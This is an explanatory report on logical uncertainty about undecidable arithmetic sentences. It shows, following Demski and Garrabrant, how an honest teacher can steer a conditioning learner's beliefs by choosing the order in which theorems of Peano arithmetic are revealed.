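# How the order in which theorems are revealed shapes a learner's beliefs about undecidable sentences

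## What does it mean to have beliefs about a sentence that no proof can settle?

Logical uncertainty is doubt about mathematical facts, as opposed to doubt about how a coin landed. Yuan (2016) points out in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* that hardly anyone could say what the 10^100th decimal digit of π is, yet most people would give each possible digit a probability of about one in ten. The digit isn't random; people are uncertain because they haven't computed it.

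A new proof can change beliefs of this kind. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) were tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture after Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between prime numbers, even though his result does not prove the conjecture. A proof may one day settle that conjecture, and enough computing would settle the digit of π. But some other sentences can be neither proved nor disproved from the axioms that mathematicians start from. A learner can still have a belief about such a sentence, and can become more or less confident in it after hearing theorems. It is much less obvious whether the order of the theorems matters too.

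### Peano arithmetic and what it leaves open

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A few basic axioms cover "the next number", addition and multiplication. The rest are induction axioms, one for each property that the language can express: if 0 has the property, and n+1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. There are infinitely many axioms, but a program can check whether any given sentence is one of them.

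A theorem of PA is a sentence that follows from the axioms by the rules of logic in finitely many steps. A sentence is refutable if its negation is a theorem. An undecidable sentence, also called independent, is neither a theorem nor refutable. Logicians also call a whole theory undecidable when no program can determine which sentences are its theorems (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*). PA is also undecidable in that sense, but here the word always describes a single sentence.

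The usual example is the consistency of PA, the claim that no derivation from PA's axioms ends in 0 = 1. Kurt Gödel showed how to code sentences and derivations as numbers, which turns this claim into the arithmetical sentence that no number codes a derivation of 0 = 1. His second incompleteness theorem implies that PA cannot prove this sentence if PA is consistent. PA cannot refute it either, provided that PA proves no false claim that a number with some checkable property exists. That condition holds if the ordinary numbers satisfy the axioms.

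Some undecidable sentences look more like everyday mathematics. Goodstein's theorem states that certain sequences of numbers all eventually reach 0. Reuben Goodstein proved it in 1944 by methods that go beyond PA, and in 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA cannot prove it. So "no proof can settle it" always means no proof from a particular set of axioms. A belief about Goodstein's theorem can be right or wrong, even though PA cannot settle it. For other sentences, it is less clear that a belief can be right or wrong. The Encyclopedia's example is the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that the usual axioms of set theory leave open. Nothing so far indicates whether it is true, false or without a truth value.

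### Completions

Since PA settles neither the consistency sentence nor its negation, one can add either to the axioms without contradiction. Adding the negation sounds perverse, because the resulting theory is consistent but proves that PA is inconsistent. The structures that satisfy this theory contain "infinite" elements larger than every ordinary number, and one of these elements satisfies PA's definition of a code for a derivation of 0 = 1, although no ordinary number does.

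Either addition leaves further sentences open, because the first incompleteness theorem applies again to the enlarged theory. To build a completion, one goes through a list of all sentences and, wherever PA and the earlier choices leave a sentence open, adds either it or its negation. The result settles every sentence and keeps every theorem of PA. Any finite number of choices leaves something open, so the choices keep branching, and there are as many completions as there are infinite sequences of coin tosses. One completion consists of the sentences true of the ordinary natural numbers, but PA does not single it out. No program can list the sentences of any completion, because no consistent theory that contains PA and can be listed by a program is complete.

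### Probabilities as weights

Suppose a learner spreads a total weight of 1 over the completions of PA and assigns each sentence a probability equal to the total weight of the completions that contain it. Every theorem then gets probability 1, every refutable sentence gets 0, and an undecidable sentence can get anything from 0 to 1. Yuan interprets this learner as knowing all of PA's consequences and being unsure only about which structure satisfying PA is the real system of natural numbers.

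Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, define the same thing without mentioning completions. They call an assignment P coherent if it obeys two rules:

- P(φ) = 1 whenever φ is a theorem.
- P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) whenever PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true.

In a coherent assignment of probabilities, the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, and a sentence is never more probable than anything it implies. Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that every coherent assignment corresponds to a weighting of completions.

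Coherence is too strict a standard for a learner with limited time. Take the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If it is true, then PA proves it, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, and a coherent learner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. A learner who has not computed the digit cannot meet that standard.

No program can calculate a coherent assignment, however fast the computer. Suppose one could, to any desired accuracy. We could then write a program that calculates each sentence's probability to within 1/4 and answers "yes" if the result is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. It would answer "yes" to every theorem, "no" to every refutable sentence, and one or the other to everything else. Because this program always halts, PA can prove which answer it gives to any sentence. Gödel's methods also supply a sentence D that PA proves equivalent to "the program does not answer 'yes' to D".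 If the program answers "yes" to D, PA refutes D, so the answer should have been "no". If it answers "no", PA proves D, so the answer should have been "yes". Either answer is wrong, so no such program can exist.

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, treat this as a general conflict between wanting probabilities for a language rich enough for science and wanting those probabilities to be computable. They also examine an older framework that gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic, whether or not PA proves it. No formula of arithmetic can define such an assignment, so no program can compute it. The assignment would also rule out any doubt about the consistency of PA.

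A realistic learner therefore has to start with a weaker requirement, usually propositional coherence, which means that it obeys the probability laws for "and", "or" and "not" but need not recognise every consequence of PA. Such a learner can give a theorem probability 0.7 because it has not seen a proof. It spreads its weight over all the assignments of true and false to sentences that respect "and", "or" and "not". Many of these assignments contradict PA, and each theorem the learner hears rules out those in which that theorem is false. Only the completions of PA remain once every theorem has been revealed. Garrabrant and colleagues describe full coherence as what a reasoner might reach after thinking forever, so a limited learner is always still working towards it.

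### Conditioning

A prior is the assignment that a learner starts with. The standard way to revise it is conditioning. On learning a theorem t, the learner drops every possibility in which t is false and scales up the rest so that the weights again total 1. The new probability of a sentence u is

P(u | t) = P(u and t) / P(t).

The philosopher David Corfield gives an example in a comment on Yuan's article. Someone has worked out a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off, and is 50% sure it is right. A friend points out that, when the height is zero, the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring. A correct formula would certainly pass this test, and the person had given a 10% probability to the formula being wrong but still passing. The prior probability of passing was therefore 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and confidence in the formula rises to 0.5 / 0.6, or about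 83%, on mathematical evidence alone.

Conditioning cannot move a probability away from 0 or 1, and it is undefined for a theorem to which the learner gave probability 0. A good prior should therefore be non-dogmatic, assigning 0 only to sentences already refuted and 1 only to sentences already proved. Conditioning is also only one way to revise beliefs. Logical inductors, for instance, use a different rule, and their beliefs behave like market prices.

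### A teacher who controls only the order

A teacher now reveals theorems of PA to the learner one at a time. The teacher is honest, asserting only theorems, and thorough, eventually revealing every one, so the teacher can choose only their order. An honest teacher never tells the learner that PA is consistent, however sure the teacher may be of it, because that sentence is not a theorem.

The teacher need not be a person. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues model the same role as a deductive process, which is a list of proved sentences that grows each day. They suggest picturing a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a shared database. One such process reveals on day n every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. This order is mechanical, but a teacher with an agenda could reveal the same theorems in a very different order.

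These theorems can affect belief in an undecidable sentence even though none of them settles it, and a well-known case from set theory shows how. The axiom of choice allows one to pick an element from each set in any collection of non-empty sets, even when no rule specifies which. The Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms, or ZF, play roughly the same role for sets as PA does for numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel* records that Gödel proved the axiom of choice consistent with ZF. Paul Cohen later showed that ZF does not prove the axiom, which is therefore undecidable in ZF.

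With choice added, however, ZF proves the Banach–Tarski paradox, which says that one can divide a ball into five pieces and move them, without stretching, to form two balls of the original size (Levy 2024, *The price of mathematical scepticism*). So ZF alone proves that choice implies the paradox, and an honest teacher may reveal this theorem. Many people who hear of the paradox find it absurd and think that no reasonable foundation of mathematics should allow it, according to Wagon (2017) in *It Is Best to Accept the Banach Tarski Paradox*. A forum essay of December 2025, *The Axiom of Choice is obviously true, the well-ordering principle obviously false*, defends choice but lists the paradox as one of the two main examples that people give when they reject the axiom.

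Conditioning reproduces this reaction. The invented figures below describe a learner who leans towards the axiom of choice, doubts the paradox, and has not noticed that the axiom implies the paradox.

| Possibility | Before the theorem | After the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Choice true, paradox true | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Choice true, paradox false | 0.40 | 0 |
| Choice false, paradox true | 0.10 | 0.17 |
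| Choice false, paradox false | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The theorem rules out the second row. Belief in choice falls from 0.60 to 0.33, and belief in the paradox rises from 0.30 to 0.50. In general, conditioning on the theorem lowers belief in choice by d(1 − P(choice)) / (1 − d), where d is the prior weight on "choice true, paradox false". Belief in choice therefore falls whenever d is positive, unless the learner was already certain of choice. A coherent learner would have started with d = 0, and the theorem would have changed nothing. This learner updates only because it had not seen that choice implies the paradox.

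Real people may be less simple than the model. Eskew (2009) quotes a contributor to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics who wondered whether people who understand the proof of the Banach-Tarski paradox are less inclined to count it against the axiom of choice than people who have only heard of it. The model can partly account for this. Someone who has only heard the result has conditioned on one theorem, whereas someone who has worked through the proof has conditioned on many, and some of the others may raise belief in choice again. A teacher could present those other theorems first or leave them until much later.

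### Three separate questions

The order in which theorems are revealed can change a learner's beliefs along the way. A student who hears today that the axiom of choice implies the paradox may doubt the axiom today, while a classmate who won't hear it until next year does not. It is harder to say how large these swings can get, though a manipulation theorem shows that a teacher can make them enormous for a broad class of learners.

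If PA settles a sentence, the belief of any non-dogmatic learner who conditions will converge whatever the order, that is, approach some fixed value as the number of revealed theorems grows without end. This is because the teacher must eventually reveal the sentence or its negation, and from then on the belief stays at 1 or 0. If the sentence is undecidable, the teacher never reveals either one, and nothing said so far stops a belief about it from swinging back and forth forever.

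The order in which theorems are revealed might change what a learner's beliefs converge to. Two students with the same prior might hear the same theorems in different orders, with one converging to 30% confidence that PA is consistent and the other to 80%. No theorem of PA would ever show either student to be mistaken.

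## When does the order of theorems affect a Bayesian learner's final beliefs?

If a Bayesian learner updates only by conditioning on the theorems it hears, their order does not affect its final beliefs. A learner who hears t₁ and then t₂ gives an undecidable sentence u the probability P(u | t₁ and t₂). Hearing them in the opposite order gives P(u | t₂ and t₁), which is the same number because the two conjunctions are true in exactly the same cases. The same argument works for any finite number of theorems. For example, a student who hears about the Banach–Tarski paradox a year after a classmate will then agree exactly with that classmate, as long as they started with the same prior and have by then heard the same theorems.

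The argument is correct if the learner conditions only on the truth of each theorem, and not also on facts such as the teacher's choice to reveal it now. The learner's beliefs after n theorems then depend only on which n theorems were revealed. But a thorough teacher never finishes, and two teachers who will each eventually reveal every theorem may never have revealed the same set at any point after they start. One of them may always be further ahead with the theorems that count against u. If order affects final beliefs, it can only do so through the finite sets of theorems revealed along the way.

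### An example with two kinds of theorem

The following example and its arithmetic are original to this report. Let u be an undecidable sentence with prior probability 1/2, and suppose there are only two kinds of theorem, a₁, a₂, a₃, … and b₁, b₂, b₃, ….

- If u is false, the learner is certain of every a. If u is true, the learner gives aₙ probability n/(n+1), so 1/2 for a₁, 2/3 for a₂ and 3/4 for a₃.
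- If u is true, the learner is certain of every b. If u is false, the learner gives bₙ probability n/(n+1).

The learner treats all these sentences as independent apart from their connection with u. Real theorems can have this form. For example, if u is the axiom of choice, then "Choice implies the Banach–Tarski paradox" is like an a, because the implication holds automatically if choice is false.

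If u is true, the first j a's have probability 1/2 × 2/3 × … × j/(j+1), which is 1/(j+1). If u is false, the first k b's have probability 1/(k+1). The odds on u therefore become (k+1) to (j+1), and

P(u | first j a's and first k b's) = (k + 1) / (j + k + 2).

In the long run, the learner's belief in u equals the share of b's among the theorems revealed so far, and the teacher controls that share.

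| Teacher's schedule | Limiting belief in u |
|---|---|
| One a, one b, and so on | 1/2 |
| Four b's for every a | 4/5 |
| Three b's for every seven a's | 3/10 |
| a's until belief is below 0.1, then b's until it is above 0.9, and so on | None |

All four teachers are honest and eventually reveal every a and every b. Two of them produce the students imagined earlier, who end up 30% and 80% confident. The example leaves out nearly all of arithmetic, so it proves nothing about PA, but it shows that order can change the final beliefs of a learner who updates by conditioning.

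### When all orders agree

P(F) is the probability that every theorem in a finite set F is true, and P(u | F) is the belief in u of a learner who has heard exactly the theorems in F. Belief in u *settles* at L if, for any margin above zero, there is a finite set of theorems after which belief stays within that margin of L, whatever further theorems the teacher adds. Mathematicians call this convergence over the finite sets ordered by inclusion. Belief in u approaches the same limit L under every presentation order if and only if it settles at L. The proof is new here but uses only routine reasoning about limits.

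Suppose belief settles at L, meaning that for any margin there is a finite set of theorems that, once revealed, keeps belief within that margin of L no matter which theorems follow. A teacher who eventually reveals every theorem will at some point have revealed all of that set, so belief converges to L whatever order the teacher uses.

Now suppose belief does not settle at L. Then there is some margin such that, whatever finite set of theorems has been revealed, a teacher can add more that put belief outside the margin. Let the teacher work down a list of all theorems, and after each one add whatever theorems are needed to push belief outside the margin again. This teacher is thorough, yet belief misses L by at least the margin infinitely often.

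A similar trick shows that if two orders lead to different limits, some other order leads to no limit at all. Suppose Alice's order leads to 0.3 and Bob's leads to 0.8. Carol follows Alice's order until her learner's belief is close to 0.3. She then picks a stage of Bob's order by which Bob has revealed every theorem she has and his learner's belief is close to 0.8, and she reveals the theorems she is missing. Her learner has now seen the same theorems as Bob's learner had at that stage, so it has the same belief. Carol then catches up with a later stage of Alice's order in the same way, and keeps alternating between the two orders forever. Her learner's belief never converges, although she reveals every theorem.

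Infinite sums behave similarly. The series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … adds up to about 0.693, but if one repeatedly takes one positive term and then two negative ones, the same terms add up to half as much. The running total at any stage depends only on which terms one has added, just as belief depends only on which theorems the learner has heard. Bernhard Riemann proved that if a series converges but would grow without bound if all its terms were positive, one can rearrange it to reach any total, or to have no total. His theorem applies to the a's and b's. Each aₙ subtracts log((n+1)/n) from the logarithm of the odds on u, and each bₙ adds the same amount. These steps shrink to zero, but the steps in either direction add up to infinity.

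### Priors that give the whole theory positive probability

P(F) never rises as a teacher reveals more theorems, so it approaches a limit, m. This limit is the same for every order, because any thorough teacher eventually reveals every finite set of theorems. One can think of m as the prior probability that all the theorems of PA are true together, or equivalently as the prior weight on the completions of PA.

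If m is positive, order cannot affect any limiting belief. To see why (this derivation is also new here), take a learner who has heard F and will later have heard a larger set G. Let q = P(G)/P(F), which is the learner's present probability that all the further theorems in G are true. Present belief in u is an average of two numbers: belief in u given G, with weight q, and belief in u given that some theorem in G is false, with weight 1 − q. Present belief and later belief can therefore differ by at most 1 − q. Since P(G) never falls below m, q is at least m/P(F), and so

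|P(u | F) − P(u | G)| ≤ 1 − m/P(F).

The right-hand side shrinks to 0 as P(F) approaches m, so belief in u converges to the probability of u given the whole theory, which is the limit of P(u and F) divided by m.

The inequality also limits how far a teacher can move a belief at any given point. If m = 0.2, a teacher who has not yet said anything might move a belief by as much as 0.8. Once P(F) has fallen to 0.25, no further lesson can move any belief by more than 0.2, and at 0.21 the bound is below 0.05. The number of surprising theorems is limited too. A theorem to which the learner gave probability 1/2 or less cuts P(F) at least in half, so three of them would take it from 1 to 0.125 or lower, which is below m. A learner with m = 0.2 can therefore meet at most two such theorems, in any order, even if the teaching never ends.

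### Recursive inseparability

No program can compute a prior with positive m, because of a fact about PA called recursive inseparability.

A separator is a program that always stops and answers "yes" to every theorem and "no" to every refutable sentence. Its task looks easier than recognising theorems, because it may give either answer to an undecidable sentence. Two sets are recursively inseparable if they have no separator.

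The self-referring sentence D, which ruled out computable coherent assignments, also rules out any separator for PA. Another proof starts from programs. For each program e, let h(e) be the sentence "e, run on its own code, stops with output 0". If e stops with output 0, the run can be verified in PA, so PA proves h(e). If e stops with output 1, PA refutes h(e) in the same way.

Suppose there were a separator. Then we could write a program E that takes the code of a program e, asks the separator about h(e), and outputs 1 if the answer is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". Now run E on its own code:

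- If the output is 0, then h(E) is a theorem, so the separator answered "yes" and the output was 1.
- If the output is 1, then h(E) is refutable, so the separator answered "no" and the output was 0.

Both cases contradict themselves, so there is no separator.

Cheng (2022), in *Effective inseparability and some applications in meta-mathematics*, describes a stronger property that PA also has. If two programs list non-overlapping sets of sentences, one containing every theorem and the other every refutable sentence, we can use the programs to calculate a sentence that is in neither set.

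Inseparability is also stronger than having no computable completion. *Essential Hereditary Undecidability* (2022) cites Andrzej Ehrenfeucht's example of a theory that has a separator even though all its consistent extensions are undecidable, which means it has no computable completion. The proof that follows would fail for this theory.

### Computable priors give PA probability zero

If a computable, propositionally coherent prior has a positive m, then some finite set F of theorems has P(F) < (4/3)m, because P(F) approaches m as F grows. A learner who has heard F gives every theorem t a probability of at least m/P(F), which is more than 3/4. If r is refutable, its negation is a theorem, so the learner gives r a probability of less than 1/4.

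As with coherent assignments, a program with the list F built in could then answer "yes" whenever a sentence's estimated probability given F is above 1/2, and "no" otherwise. That program would be a separator, which is impossible, so m = 0. We don't have to know which finite set F would work, because its existence is enough for the contradiction.

This form of the argument was worked out for this report, but the result is not new. Bienvenu and Porter (2014), in *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes*, credit Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare with the more general result that no coin-tossing program can produce a completion of PA with positive probability. A computable prior would give us such a program, because we could draw truth values for one sentence after another with the probabilities the prior specifies, and the output would be a completion with probability m.

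Bienvenu and Porter also show how fast a computable prior loses compatibility with PA. In a list of all sentences, the prior probability that the truth values of the first n are compatible with PA falls at a computable rate as n grows. A program can find an n that brings this probability below any chosen threshold, such as 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8. It searches for refutations, crosses off each pattern of truth values that it finds to contradict PA, and stops when the total probability of the remaining patterns is below the threshold. "One of the remaining patterns is correct" is then a theorem, and the learner gave it a probability below the threshold. After the learner has been taught any finite number of theorems, its new beliefs are again computable and propositionally coherent, so it still gives some theorems a probability below one in a million.

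A prior can have m = 0 without being dogmatic about any sentence. Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, discuss the rule that every sentence that could be true should get positive probability, on the grounds that probability zero should mean impossibility. A computable prior can give positive probability to every finite conjunction of theorems. But the full set of PA's theorems is not a sentence, and the prior gives probability zero to all of them being true together, even though that is possible.

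This gap also limits a standard convergence guarantee for Bayesian learners. Suppose a learner will find out, in a fixed order, whether each of t₁, t₂, t₃, … is true. By probability theory, the learner must assign probability 1 to its belief in u converging. Convergence can still fail in cases whose total probability is zero. When m = 0, the learner's actual situation, in which every tₙ is true, has probability zero, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

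### Zero probability does not prove that order matters

When m = 0, the bound 1 − m/P(F) is always 1, so it rules nothing out. Order dependence is then possible, but not guaranteed. For example, suppose the only theorems are s₁, s₂, s₃, …, and the learner treats them as fair coin tosses independent of u. After n theorems P(F) is 1/2ⁿ, so m = 0, yet the learner's belief in u never changes, whatever the order. Garrabrant and colleagues write in *Logical Induction* that conditional probabilities "may misbehave" when the probabilities of longer and longer conjunctions of PA's axioms go to zero. A prior over all of arithmetic cannot make u independent of every theorem, since some theorems mention u. *An Untrollable Mathematician* states that a teacher can drive the beliefs of a learner with such a prior arbitrarily far up or down by order alone. That result requires a separate proof because it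 does not follow from m = 0 alone.

### Priors that a program can only approximate

The zero-probability result applies to priors that a program can calculate to any requested accuracy. Under a weaker requirement, a program only has to produce estimates that converge to each sentence's probability, and no one can tell how far off the current estimate is. Some priors that meet this weaker requirement give PA positive probability.

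*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* builds a prior from a single completion of a version of PA with extra vocabulary. The construction goes through a list of all sentences and adds each one that is consistent with the theory and the earlier additions. No program can decide whether a sentence is consistent in this way, but a program can treat it as consistent until it finds a contradiction, then correct the mistake and everything that depended on it. The verdict on each sentence changes only finitely many times. The resulting prior gives every sentence probability 0 or 1, so conditioning never changes it. The paper therefore averages several completions, each built from a different starting point, which allows intermediate probabilities for undecidable sentences.

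Every theorem still has probability 1 under that average, so m = 1 and no theorem changes a belief. The same is true of any coherent prior, including one that Abram Demski proposed in 2012, which *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty: A Modification to the Demski Prior* calls "computably approximable". A learner that mixes the two kinds of prior can still learn from theorems. In an example that is new here, the mixture gives half its weight to a coherent prior C with C(u) = 0.6 and half to the learner with the a's and b's, so m = 1/2. After nine a's and thirty-nine b's, the original learner's belief in u is 0.80, while the mixture's is about 0.61. The mixture's belief goes to 0.6 in every order, whereas the original learner's can end up almost anywhere, depending on the order.

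The kind of approximation one allows matters. The universal semimeasure is, roughly, a weighted mixture of every assignment that a program can approximate from below, with estimates that only rise. It too gives the completions of PA probability zero. Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that one cannot get approximately coherent beliefs by conditioning it on more of PA's axioms each day. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) contrasts it with the limiting beliefs of a logical inductor, which do give the completions of PA positive probability. A program can approximate those beliefs too, but only if its estimates can fall as well as rise.

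A learner with an approximable prior has to act on estimates because it has no direct access to its exact probabilities. The guarantee that order does not matter applies only to the exact conditional probabilities, not to the estimates, which may still be far off when the next theorem arrives.

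## How far can a teacher who tells only truths push such a learner?

If a learner starts from a computable prior and updates by conditioning, an honest teacher can push its belief in an undecidable sentence arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, as many times as the teacher likes. Abram Demski's post *All Mathematicians are Trollable* gives the proof, and calls a learner "trollable" if someone can manipulate its beliefs just by choosing which proofs to show it. Most of the post concerns a learner who is told that sentences are provable, but Theorem 3, the simpler version, concerns a learner who is told the theorems themselves. Demski credits the proof of Theorem 3 mainly to Scott Garrabrant.

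### A single push

Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and a learner who has not computed it gives this a probability of 1/10. The learner also gives the consistency of PA a probability of 1/2 and sees no connection between the two claims. The teacher now reveals the theorem "If PA is consistent, then the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7."

"If PA is consistent, then the digit is a 7" is a theorem because PA proves that the digit is a 7, and a provable sentence follows from anything. But the learner doesn't know that PA proves it. As with the axiom of choice and the Banach–Tarski paradox, the theorem rules out only the cases in which the first claim is true and the second is false, which here means that PA is consistent and the digit is not a 7. The learner had given these cases nine-tenths of the probability of "PA is consistent", so the odds on consistency fall from 1:1 to 1:10, and belief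 in it falls from 1/2 to 1/11.

In general, let x be any sentence that the learner neither fully believes nor fully disbelieves, and let t be a theorem. The teacher reveals "not-x or t", which is how logic reads "if x, then t". Of the cases in which x is true, only those in which t is also true survive. Every case in which x is false survives. So

new odds on x = P(x and t) / P(not-x) = P(t | x) × old odds on x.

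If t has probability at most 1/2 given x, the odds on x fall by at least half. To raise the odds instead, the teacher picks a theorem t′ that has probability at most 1/2 given not-x, and reveals "x or t′". This keeps all the weight on x and at most half the weight on not-x, so the odds on x at least double.

The consequences of x used here are all true, and the push works only because the learner doubts them. Showing the learner that x has false consequences would refute x outright, as a commenter points out under Demski's hand-drawn version of the argument, *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*.

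### Why a suitable theorem always exists

Some learners might have every digit of π built in, so the teacher can't rely on digits. Theorem 3 covers any computable, propositionally coherent prior that gives every theorem positive probability. For any such prior, and any sentence x with probability strictly between 0 and 1, some theorem t has P(t | x) ≤ 1/2.

To prove this, suppose every theorem has a probability above 1/2 given x. Every refutable sentence then has a probability below 1/2 given x, because its negation is a theorem. A program that compared P(s | x) with 1/2 for each sentence s would therefore separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which recursive inseparability rules out. So some theorem t has a probability of at most 1/2 given x. The same argument with not-x in place of x gives t′.

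The program has to compare a probability with exactly 1/2, which it can do if the prior's values are exact fractions. But the definition of computability used by Mercier and colleagues only requires a program that estimates values to any requested accuracy, and such estimates may never show whether a value is exactly 1/2 or slightly more.

A little slack solves the problem (this repair is new here). If every theorem had a probability above 0.6 given x, every refutable sentence would have one below 0.4, and estimates accurate to within 0.1 would be enough to tell them apart. So some theorem t has a probability of at most 0.6 given x. Applying the argument again, with "x and t" in place of x, gives a second theorem s whose probability is at most 0.6 given both. The sentence "t and s" is also a theorem, and its probability given x is at most 0.36. (If "x and t" had probability 0, t would do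 by itself.)

Demski's condition that every theorem has positive probability still allows a learner to give "x and t" probability 0 for some theorem t. Revealing t would then take belief in x to 0 permanently. A teacher who wants to be able to move belief in x both up and down needs a learner that gives positive probability to every sentence PA does not refute. If x is undecidable, no finite set of theorems can then bring belief in x to 0 or 1. The rest of this section assumes such a learner.

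### Ten pushes, and how the teacher undoes them

Suppose a learner gives x a probability of 1/2 and treats ten theorems t₁, …, t₁₀ as fair coin tosses, independent of each other and of x. The teacher first reveals "not-x or t₁" through "not-x or t₁₀", and later the theorems themselves.

| What the learner has heard | Odds on x | Belief in x |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 to 1 | 1/2 |
| The first of the "not-x or t" sentences | 1 to 2 | 1/3 |
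| The first three | 1 to 8 | 1/9 |
| All ten | 1 to 1024 | 1/1025 |
| All ten, then t₁ to t₅ | 1 to 32 | 1/33 |
| All ten, then t₁ to t₁₀ | 1 to 1 | 1/2 |

After ten pushes, the learner thinks that x can be true only if ten coins all land heads, so its belief in x has fallen by a factor of about 500. It is still unsure about the coins, and gives t₁ a probability of 513/1025, barely above a half. The ten "not-x or t" sentences it heard were not very surprising, even taken together. At the start, it gave a probability of just over 1/2 to all ten being true, because they are all true if x is false.

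Revealing t₁ makes "not-x or t₁" redundant, since t₁ already implies it. Once the learner knows all ten theorems, its beliefs are the same as if the teacher had revealed only those ten. The learner treats the theorems as unrelated to x, so its belief in x returns to 1/2.

A thorough teacher has to reveal t₁ to t₁₀ eventually, so these particular pushes cannot last. But the teacher can keep pushing with new theorems. After any finite number of lessons, the learner's beliefs are still computable, propositionally coherent and non-dogmatic, so there is still a theorem that the learner doubts given x, and the teacher can use it for the next push.

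A reader of Demski's post asked what would happen if the source of theorems always followed "x implies t" with "not-x implies t", and expected belief in x to keep moving but stay within a certain range. Together, the two sentences are equivalent to t, so this teacher is revealing ordinary theorems one after another. In the coin-toss example, each pair returns belief in x to where it was. In general, though, revealing t multiplies the odds on x by P(t | x) / P(t | not-x), and the product of these ratios need not stay within bounds. In the earlier example with the a's and b's, revealing enough a's in a row brings belief in u as close to 0 as the teacher likes.

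### Steering a belief to 0 or to 1

Theorem 3 covers how far a teacher can push a belief at a given time. A thorough teacher can also control where the belief ends up. For any undecidable x, some order that omits no theorem makes belief in x converge to 0, and another such order makes it converge to 1. The proof below is original to this report.

Let s₁, s₂, s₃, … be a list of all the theorems of PA. The teacher reveals them in this order, but lowers the learner's belief in x before revealing each one. Revealing sₙ could raise that belief again, so the teacher has to know beforehand how large the increase could be.

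Suppose the learner has heard a finite set F of theorems, and let c be P(sₙ | not-x and F). Revealing sₙ keeps a share c of the weight on not-x and at most all of the weight on x, so it multiplies the odds on x by at most 1/c. The teacher pushes with sentences of the form "not-x or t", which never remove weight from not-x, so c stays the same however many times the teacher pushes. The teacher can therefore calculate c, push until the odds on x are at most c/2ⁿ, and then reveal sₙ, which leaves the odds at most 1/2ⁿ.

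For example, suppose the next theorem is s₅, the learner gives it a probability of 1/100 given not-x, and the odds on x are even. Revealing s₅ can multiply the odds by at most 100, so to stay at or below 1/32 afterward, they must first fall to 1/3200. This takes at most twelve halvings.

Further pushes only lower the odds, and each later sₙ puts them below a smaller bound. Belief in x therefore converges to 0, even though the teacher reveals every theorem. If the teacher swaps the roles of x and not-x, belief converges to 1. Two learners with the same prior can thus hear the same theorems in different orders and approach opposite certainties about x, although neither reaches certainty at any finite time. The argument doesn't show that belief can converge to a value strictly between 0 and 1, because a single push may be too large to land near a chosen value.

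A program can find these orders if it has the code for the learner's prior. It lists theorems by checking every possible proof in turn. For each push, it searches the list until it can confirm that some theorem has probability below 1/2, given x and everything revealed so far. This search always ends because some theorem always has such a probability of 0.36 or lower. The sentence x has to be undecidable, but the program doesn't need a proof that it is.

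The teacher can even do without the search. In a follow-up post, *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, Demski notes that the factor of 1/2 affects only the speed. Weaker pushes also work as long as the product of their factors goes to 0, and using every theorem in turn as t is enough to ensure this. For a learner who hears the theorems themselves, the reason is short. After the learner has heard "not-x or s₁" up to "not-x or s_N", the odds on x are

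P(x and s₁ and … and s_N) / P(not-x).

The top line is at most the probability that s₁ to s_N are all true, which goes to 0 as N grows because a computable prior gives PA probability zero. The same list of implications therefore works against every learner of this kind. The prior affects only how many of them the teacher needs before revealing each sₙ.

### Beliefs that never settle

Since a teacher can push a belief up or down at any time, a thorough teacher can also prevent it from converging. At stage n, the teacher pushes belief in x below 1/n, then above 1 − 1/n, and then reveals sₙ. Belief in x therefore keeps returning to values near 0 and near 1.

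Theorem 2 of Demski's post is a similar claim about the learner who hears that sentences are provable. Given any sequence of theorems, the teacher can insert extra ones so that the learner's belief in some sentences never converges. At stage n, the teacher takes the first n suitable sentences, at least halves the odds on each of them n times, and then at least doubles those odds n times.

A fixed number of pushes is not enough, because one doubling might actually multiply the odds by a million, and the next round of halvings might not undo that. The teacher can avoid this by setting a target, such as belief below 1/n, and pushing until the learner's belief reaches it.

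With targets, a single order can keep belief in every undecidable sentence swinging between its low and high targets forever. This extension is also new here, and it is simplest if the prior's values are exact fractions. The teacher lists all the sentences of arithmetic. At stage n, the teacher goes through the first n and pushes belief in each one down to its low target and then up to its high target, skipping any in which belief is already 0 or 1. Pushing belief in one sentence may disturb belief in the others, but every undecidable sentence is pushed at every stage from some point on. The teacher doesn't need to know which sentences are undecidable, because any sentence that PA settles is skipped once the list s₁, s₂, s₃, … has reached it or its negation.

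### Learners who condition on "t is provable"

Demski's Theorems 1 and 2 concern a learner from an earlier post, *Naturalistic Logical Updates*. This learner conditions on "PA proves t" instead of on t, so it treats a proof from its own theorem-prover like one from any other computer. Its beliefs respect GLS, a logic of provability that includes the principle "if PA proves t, then t". A program can check whether something follows in GLS, and the earlier post used this to construct a computable prior. It left open whether the learner's beliefs would converge as proofs came in.

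By Theorem 1, the teacher can always find a theorem whose provability at least halves the odds on "PA does not refute x". In GLS, x implies this claim, so belief in x is driven down too. This works only if the learner thinks PA might refute x, and the upward push works only if it thinks PA might prove x. Both pushes therefore fail on a sentence the learner is already sure is undecidable. That certainty does not protect a learner who conditions on the theorems themselves, and Demski calls that version slightly worse.

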